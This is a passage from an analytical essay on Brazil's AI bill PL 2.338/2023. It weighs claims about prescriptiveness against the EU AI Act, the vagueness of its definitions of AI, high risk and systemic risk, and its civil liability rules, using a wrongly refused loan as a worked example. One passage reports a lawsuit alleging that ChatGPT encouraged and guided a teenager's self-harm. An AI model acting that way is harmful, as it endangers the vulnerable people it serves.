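Eighteen months earlier, Mendes had written that the bill mirrored the European law in many ways. The two statements are compatible, because they concern different texts and a bill can resemble a law without copying it. Still, the later text kept the risk tiers and the prohibitions, and the first text already contained the rights chapter that she had offered as proof of originality in 2023. Her emphasis changed more than the bill's structure did. In 2023 she and Kira expected the EU's agreement to give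 Brazilian regulation momentum, while in 2025 she and her co-authors cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on the danger that a rigid model was making Europe less competitive. They conceded that the European law might have serious faults but denied that Brazil's bill shared them.

#### Is the Brazilian bill less prescriptive?

The three authors called the European law a tome of more than 200 pages and said that Brazil had chosen a less prescriptive model. A month earlier, ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) had counted 68 duties in the Senate text and 43 in the EU AI Act, which seems to show that the Brazilian text is more prescriptive.

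ITS Rio adapted a table that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had made for the European law, and used it to record who must comply with each provision of the Brazilian bill. Of the 68 duties it found, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk systems, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector. The European law names six kinds of actor, which ITS Rio reduced to three to match the Brazilian categories of developer, distributor and deployer (whoever puts a system to use). It merged distributors with product manufacturers and found no Brazilian counterpart for importers. The institute called the study preliminary and exploratory.

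The total depends heavily on what counts as one duty. Putting a standard icon on an AI service counts as one, as does carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment, which could take weeks. Six entries are people's rights restated as duties. Another six, from Article 69, are broad aims for the public sector, such as promoting Portuguese language and culture. Four duties for high-risk systems appear twice because the bill lists them separately for deployers and developers.

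Leaving out the public-sector entries, the six rights and the four repetitions reduces the Brazilian total from 68 to 44, almost the same as the European total of 43. The reduced count is not fairer, because similar cuts would shorten the European list too, and honouring a right takes work. But it shows that little can be concluded from the original gap, which depends heavily on what is counted.

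In the matrix, half of the Brazilian duties fall on developers, distributors and deployers alike, while 41 of the 43 European duties fall on developers and only 14 on distributors. A Brazilian company that uses someone else's system might therefore bear a larger share of the duties than its European equivalent. This is a real difference between the two laws, but it does not favour the bill's defenders.

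They do have a point about the level of detail. According to the matrix, the Senate text requires documentation "in an adequate format". The EU AI Act has an annex setting out what technical documentation must contain. The Brazilian bill may list more duties but prescribe less about how to fulfil each one, a difference that counting pages or duties doesn't capture.

#### Does it act after the fact?

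Bioni, Mendes and Almeida also contrast the bill's "ex post" approach with Europe's "ex ante" rules, which apply before a product reaches the market. But the bill requires other work in advance besides the impact assessment. ITS Rio lists a preliminary document on a system's level of risk, a check by distributors before a high-risk system goes on the market, and an early assessment of generative AI for systemic risks.

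The paper calls the approach "deferred", which allows a more charitable reading. Congress would set general duties now, and sector regulators would add detailed rules once they had seen how hospitals, banks or schools used AI. The Senate text does leave them room to do this. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in the European law, the provider checks its own product before selling it, so that law isn't a licensing system either. Both laws require work in advance and supervision later, though Brazil's leaves more of the detail to be settled later.

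### Europe's revisions and other models

Critics of European influence can now point to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Senator Marcos Pontes argued in Congresso em Foco that the EU and the United Kingdom had both regulated AI and then had to revise their procedures, and that Brazil should learn from them. The British example is doubtful, because a November 2023 note by the business coalition, published by ABES (2023), listed the United Kingdom with Japan, Singapore and Australia among the countries that had deliberately chosen principles and voluntary agreements.

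The proposed delay supports Ramos's warning about untested rules, though more on their timing than on the duties themselves. Companies cannot plan for a duty until the standard explaining it is finished. Brazil could have the same problem, because the feature that makes its bill less prescriptive also makes companies wait for regulators. In its note, the coalition opposing the bill suggested a partial remedy, which was to presume that companies following international standards comply with the law. The EU AI Act has a similar presumption for companies that follow European standards.

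Brazil also has a home-grown alternative, a state law from Goiás that its supporters have promoted as a national model. Bioni and colleagues rejected it as closer to Texas's strategy of deregulating to attract Silicon Valley companies. They said it puts the rights of AI developers and operators ahead of those of affected people, devotes two chapters to attracting data centres and implies simpler environmental rules. A unit under the state's government secretariat would enforce the law, and they considered that unit vulnerable to political interference. They feared that under a federal version Brazil would export data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to its population, and they cited faulty facial recognition in Goiás.

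There is a reasonable case for the Goiás approach. Brazil needs computing capacity, as Juliano Maranhão told the Senate, and a state that offers developers clear rights and quick decisions may get it sooner. A policy that fails in one state does less damage than a mistaken federal law. People in Goiás would also keep some protection, because federal consumer and data protection law still applies to AI. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describes how the consumer group Idec used consumer law against ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line. The company had to pay R$500,000 for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent.

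That case also shows the limits of relying on existing law. Idec had to go to court after ViaQuatro had collected the data, and a family wrongly refused a benefit may have no organisation to sue on its behalf. The Goiás law might well attract data centres, but its supporters would still have to explain how that family could find out what went wrong and get the decision corrected.

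## Whether the definitions are too vague and the liability rules too strict

Under the 2023 text, a company's liability for harm depended on how the law classified its product. High-risk systems carried strict liability, most other AI carried presumed fault, and software that did not count as AI stayed under the ordinary law. A company unsure of the classification could not know whether it would have to pay for harm it had taken care to avoid. Its own first assessment would not settle the matter, because a judge might disagree years later in a lawsuit. Critics therefore argued that vague terms combined with heavy liability would make lawsuits unpredictable.

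### What counts as AI

Article 4 of the 2023 text, as published by the Senado Federal, defined an AI system as a computer system with some degree of autonomy, "designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives". The system had to use machine learning, "logic and knowledge representation", or both, and be intended to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that could influence a real or virtual environment.

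A bank's staff might write the rules for a credit score by hand. An applicant gains 50 points for five years in the same job and loses 100 for an unpaid bill, and the software refuses anyone below a fixed total. The software has learned nothing from data. A lawyer could argue that it is still AI under the words about logic, because programmers have long built "expert systems" out of rules like these and its output is plainly a decision. A lawyer could also argue that it does not "infer" anything, because the staff worked out how to tell good borrowers from bad ones and the software only adds up the points. The answer mattered a great deal because Article 17 put credit rating on the high-risk list.

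The Senate text no longer names any techniques, which should keep the definition from becoming outdated as quickly. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, described the version that the committee approved five days before the floor vote. In their English summary, an AI system "processes data or information to generate outcomes" such as predictions, content or decisions. Taken literally, "processes" would cover the hand-written score and probably most of the bank's spreadsheets. If courts read the Senate's wording in the narrower sense of "infer", it would be as doubtful as before whether the score counts as an AI system.

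The senators did not make the definition of AI much clearer, but the bank has less at stake under their text because credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list. If the score counted as AI, the bank would have to respect the bill's general rights but not carry out an impact assessment.

### What counts as high-risk

Article 17 of the 2023 text listed fourteen high-risk purposes rather than giving a general definition of high risk. Some entries were broad. One, "applications in the area of health", would, read literally, include software that books clinic appointments.

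The Senate text narrows several entries on the high-risk list by adding conditions. A medical system counts as high-risk only if it assists with diagnosis or procedures and involves significant risks to health, and a system for selecting students counts only if it is a determining factor in the result. *Desvendando o Projeto de Lei nº 2.338/2023*, an August 2025 study by FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, tells companies that a listed use is high-risk only if the system has real influence on the outcome.

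The appointment software now falls outside the list, but other products are harder to place. Suppose a hospital uses a program to sort X-rays by urgency for the radiologist. A doctor still makes every diagnosis, but a patient whose scan is ranked last may wait too long. It is hard to say in advance whether that risk is "significant". The old entry was easy to apply but covered too much. Narrowing it made it fairer but also less predictable, so businesses that wanted a shorter list and more certainty could not fully have both.

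Even the status of credit scoring is slightly uncertain. The Senate list includes systems that determine access to essential private services, and a lawyer might argue that a loan is such a service. The argument looks weak because the senators dropped the specific entry for credit, but a cautious lender would want the question settled.

Another amendment dealt with Mateus Costa-Ribeiro's complaint that even a model for telling cats from dogs would need a preliminary assessment. Article 13 of the 2023 text did require one for every AI system. According to FIEMG, the Senate text requires one only for high-risk, generative and general-purpose systems. This reduces the work for companies, but the rule is slightly circular, because a company must do the assessment if its system is high-risk, and it needs the assessment to find out whether the system is high-risk.

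#### Systemic risk

The 2023 text mentioned systemic risks in one of its principles but did not define them. The Senate text defines them as potential negative effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights" (quoted in Mulholland, 2026, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*).

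The hand-written credit score clearly falls outside this definition, since it does only one job and generates nothing. A company that adapts a large language model to legal documents is a harder case. Juliano Maranhão gave the senators this example of how firms would build on such models. The product may still answer questions about almost anything, and a mistake could cause someone to lose a court case. The definition gives no number of users or amount of computing power at which such mistakes become systemic.

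A company needs to know whether its system meets this definition, because the classification brings heavy duties. FIEMG explains that before selling the system, the developer would have to document its tests and the risks it could not remove, publish a summary of the training data, and design the system to use less energy. The complaint about vagueness is stronger against this definition than against the definition of AI. The drafters' replies from 2023 do not address it, because the Senate added the definition later.

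### Too vague or too detailed?

Pedro Ramos made nearly the opposite complaint on RedeGN, that the bill had too many specific duties and a risk list that would quickly become outdated. IAB, a national institute of lawyers, similarly warned about the July 2024 substitute that rules based on technological standards soon become obsolete. It wanted the law to regulate uses of technology through general principles. The bill already classified risk mostly by use. Its main reference to particular techniques was in the 2023 definition of AI, and the senators removed that reference.

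Both complaints can be right, because a law can specify duties in detail while leaving unclear who has them. Article 24 of the 2023 text set out four stages and nine items for an impact assessment. Article 18 let the authority add a use to the high-risk list if it met any one of nine criteria. One criterion was that the system could negatively affect the use of a service, which almost any software could do if it failed. A company would therefore know what an assessment had to contain, but not whether it would later have to do one.

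#### Bioni's reply

Bruno Bioni defended some of this looseness as deliberate. He told the October 2023 hearing that the bill did not try to rigidly define high or excessive risk (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). He noted that the rival bills gave no express power to reclassify risks. He thought wide consultation would make the regulator harder to capture, but accepted that the bill could spell out the regulator's own accountability better.

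Bioni was right about the list, because Article 18 required the authority to consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and study the regulatory impact before changing it. But Article 13 let the authority reclassify a single company's system after giving notice, without public consultation. A startup with one product has more reason to worry about that power than about changes to the list. According to FIEMG, the Senate text provides a partial remedy by letting companies petition against a classification they dispute.

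The power to update the list also answers Ramos's worry that it would become outdated, yet Brasil de Fato reported an effort to stop the SIA from adding any new high-risk uses. A closed list would have given companies more certainty, but it would have aged as Ramos feared. The senators kept the power, as the drafters wanted, and tied it to the likelihood and severity of harm. Zanatta and Rielli note that in the final week Gomes removed risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the criteria.

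Bioni replied to people who wanted only general principles that a law can include minimum procedures and still be based on principles, and that the procedures show the legislator takes those principles seriously. Article 8 of the 2023 text, for example, gave a rejected borrower the right to a free explanation within fifteen days, a deadline the company could extend once. This reply is convincing as an answer to supporters of PL 21/2020, but not to someone who accepts the procedures and asks which products they cover.

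#### Alves's reply

Fabrício da Mota Alves told the senators that people complained about the absence of rules on subjects such as fake news and then criticised the commission for proposing clear ones. He thought a robust law would give society better tools to enforce it, while a loose one would leave a dangerous margin for interpretation.

He did not show that the same people held both positions, so he did not establish that anyone had contradicted themselves. He also remarked that in Brazil the interpretation of a law may depart from its text, however carefully it is drafted. If so, detailed drafting can provide only limited legal certainty, though it may still be better than leaving judges with a few principles.

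### The liability rules

Under Article 27 of the 2023 text, an AI system's supplier or operator (the company or public body using it) would have had to repair in full any harm the system caused, however autonomous it was. The Senate text leaves most of these liability questions to existing law.

| Question | 2023 text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk and excessive-risk systems | Strict liability (Article 27) | Civil Code or special legislation; the judge considers autonomy and risk (Article 36) |
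| Other AI systems | Presumed fault (Article 27) | The same rule as above (Article 36) |
| Burden of proof | On the defendant for systems below high risk (Article 27) | The judge reverses it if the victim is at a disadvantage or proof would be too onerous (Article 37) |
| Defences | A short list (Article 28) | Those in the legislation that applies |
| Consumer cases | Consumer Protection Code continues to apply (Article 29) | Consumer Protection Code continues to apply (Article 35) |

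Article 28 gave companies few defenses. A company could prove that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the harm came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from an external event outside its control. Careful testing and compliance with the law were not among these defenses, so they could help only a company facing presumed fault.

Critics reasonably objected to how Article 27 grouped systems. A recruiter using a lawful, well-documented CV filter faced the same liability rule as a company that released a prohibited system to manipulate people. Only the company would face a fine for breaking the ban, but both would owe compensation without proof of fault.

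The Senate text is milder, but how much milder depends on the judge. FIEMG explains that the Civil Code normally requires fault but imposes strict liability for activities that by their nature create risk for others. A judge might well include high-risk AI systems among them. FIEMG also says Article 37 allows judges to reverse the burden of proof, but under the wording Mulholland quotes, the judge "will" reverse it when the conditions are met.

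### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan to buy a car. The lender uses a scoring model it bought from a software firm. A fault in the model makes it count a debt she repaid two years ago, so the lender refuses her and she loses her deposit on the car.

Under the 2023 text, scoring her credit was a high-risk use of AI. She could claim from both the lender and the software firm without proving that either had been careless. She would still have to show that the faulty score led to the refusal and that the refusal cost her the deposit. Each company would be liable in proportion to its part in the harm, but Article 27 did not explain how to measure each company's part.

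The lender could not escape liability by showing that it had chosen a reputable supplier. It might blame the software firm as a third party, but that defence worked only if the firm was solely responsible, and the lender had itself relied on the score. As a consumer, she could also use the Consumer Protection Code, which already imposes strict liability for defective products and services.

The Senate text removed the bill's strict liability rule, but a consumer with a claim against a lender can still sue under the Consumer Protection Code. If the model is so opaque that she cannot reasonably prove what went wrong, the judge must reverse the burden of proof. Her claim may therefore have much the same outcome. She loses more protection before the lawsuit, because the bill's rights to an explanation and to contest the decision cover only high-risk systems, though, as FIEMG points out, the data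 protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions.

The result changes more if the applicant is a shop seeking working capital and the court does not treat it as a consumer. Article 17's entry on credit covered only natural persons, so the shop's claim would have come under presumed fault in the 2023 text. Under the Senate text, the judge decides whether fault or strict liability applies to the lender's activity and whether to reverse the burden of proof. The lender is likely to owe less than under strict liability, but it is less able to predict which rule will apply.

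If the bank's hand-written score replaced the bought model, the woman would still have her consumer claim whether or not the score counted as AI. The shop could lose the benefit of Article 37 if the court decided that the score was not AI. The uncertain definition therefore matters most for people and companies outside consumer law. Strict liability was less new to businesses that sell to consumers than critics of the 2023 text suggested.

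### Critics on both sides

In 2023 the business coalition objected that the liability rules were too strict, and the senators addressed this by replacing them. In 2025 CNI still objected to covering low-risk systems at all. On liability, its objection would have been stronger against the 2023 text, which would have required even a spam filter's supplier to prove that it was not at fault.

Bernardo Grossi, who wrote the liability chapter in the FIEMG study, called "high risk" and "excessive risk" foreign terms that do not fit Brazilian liability theory. He thought rules parallel to the Civil Code would produce conflicting interpretations and great legal uncertainty. He also thought special rules might be unnecessary, because the existing codes cover risky activities and defective products.

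The study sometimes misdescribes the text it criticises. It is supposed to cover the December 2024 version, but its chapter on definitions describes the "suppliers" and "operators" of the 2023 text. Grossi also wrote that a system's risk class determines which kind of liability applies. That was the commission's rule, but under Article 36 the risk class is one factor for the judge to consider. His warning about a parallel regime therefore applies much better to the 2023 text. His point about unfamiliar terms still holds, because judges would have to fit the bill's risk levels into a code that does not use them.

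Grossi regretted that Congress had not discussed compulsory insurance. A policy could compensate the rejected borrower even if the software firm went bankrupt, and the firm would pay a regular premium instead of facing an unpredictable loss. But insurers would need some record of claims to set that premium, and a startup would have to pay it before it had many customers.

Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, agrees with Grossi that the Senate rules mostly repeat existing law, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks losing the commission's two-level regime weakens victims' protection and gives companies less reason to prevent harm. She also quotes the jurists Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argued in 2019 that new technological questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. Legal scholars therefore disagreed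 about whether the 2023 rules were too strict.

Her main concern is causation. She discusses a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and guided his self-harm over months. The model generates words by probability, so a court cannot easily trace the death to one design decision. Mulholland suggests that courts consider how likely a given configuration is to cause that type of harm, whether the company could foresee the risk, and how much each company contributed.

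This is a serious problem, but strict liability alone would not have solved it, because victims who no longer had to prove fault would still have had to prove that the system caused the harm. Article 37 of the Senate text may help more, because it lets the judge shift the burden of proof for all the requirements of liability, including causation. Victims would still have to persuade the judge that the conditions for shifting it exist.

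### The drafters' defence

Mendes told the October 2023 hearing that always holding a person or company responsible agreed with UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD's principles, according to the Senado Federal transcript. This principle is a good reason to stop a lender from blaming its software, but it does not show that the lender should pay when it has done nothing wrong, since a fault-based law also holds people and companies responsible. Mendes does not seem to have replied directly to the charge that strict liability went too far.

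Mendes and Beatriz Kira came closer to answering the criticism of the liability rules in December 2023, when they presented those rules as part of what made the bill rights-based. A right not to suffer discrimination is worth little if the victim cannot get compensation. But accepting this general appeal to rights does not settle whether a legislator should choose strict liability, presumed fault or ordinary fault.

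Thiago Sombra offered the senators a more practical idea from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Labels and digital marks could record what each company in the supply chain had done and help set limits on its liability. In the loan case, such a record might show whether the fault came from the software firm's training or the lender's settings. Sombra proposed this as a possible addition, which suggests he thought the draft was incomplete. The Senate text goes some way towards it by requiring companies in the chain to share information and technical access, according to FIEMG.

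Zanatta and Rielli, writing for Bioni's organisation, listed civil liability among the subjects that the Senate had "maintained". The Senate kept the chapter on liability but dropped the commission's rules. By July 2025, Mendes and Bioni were defending a bill from which senators had removed the strict liability its critics disliked.
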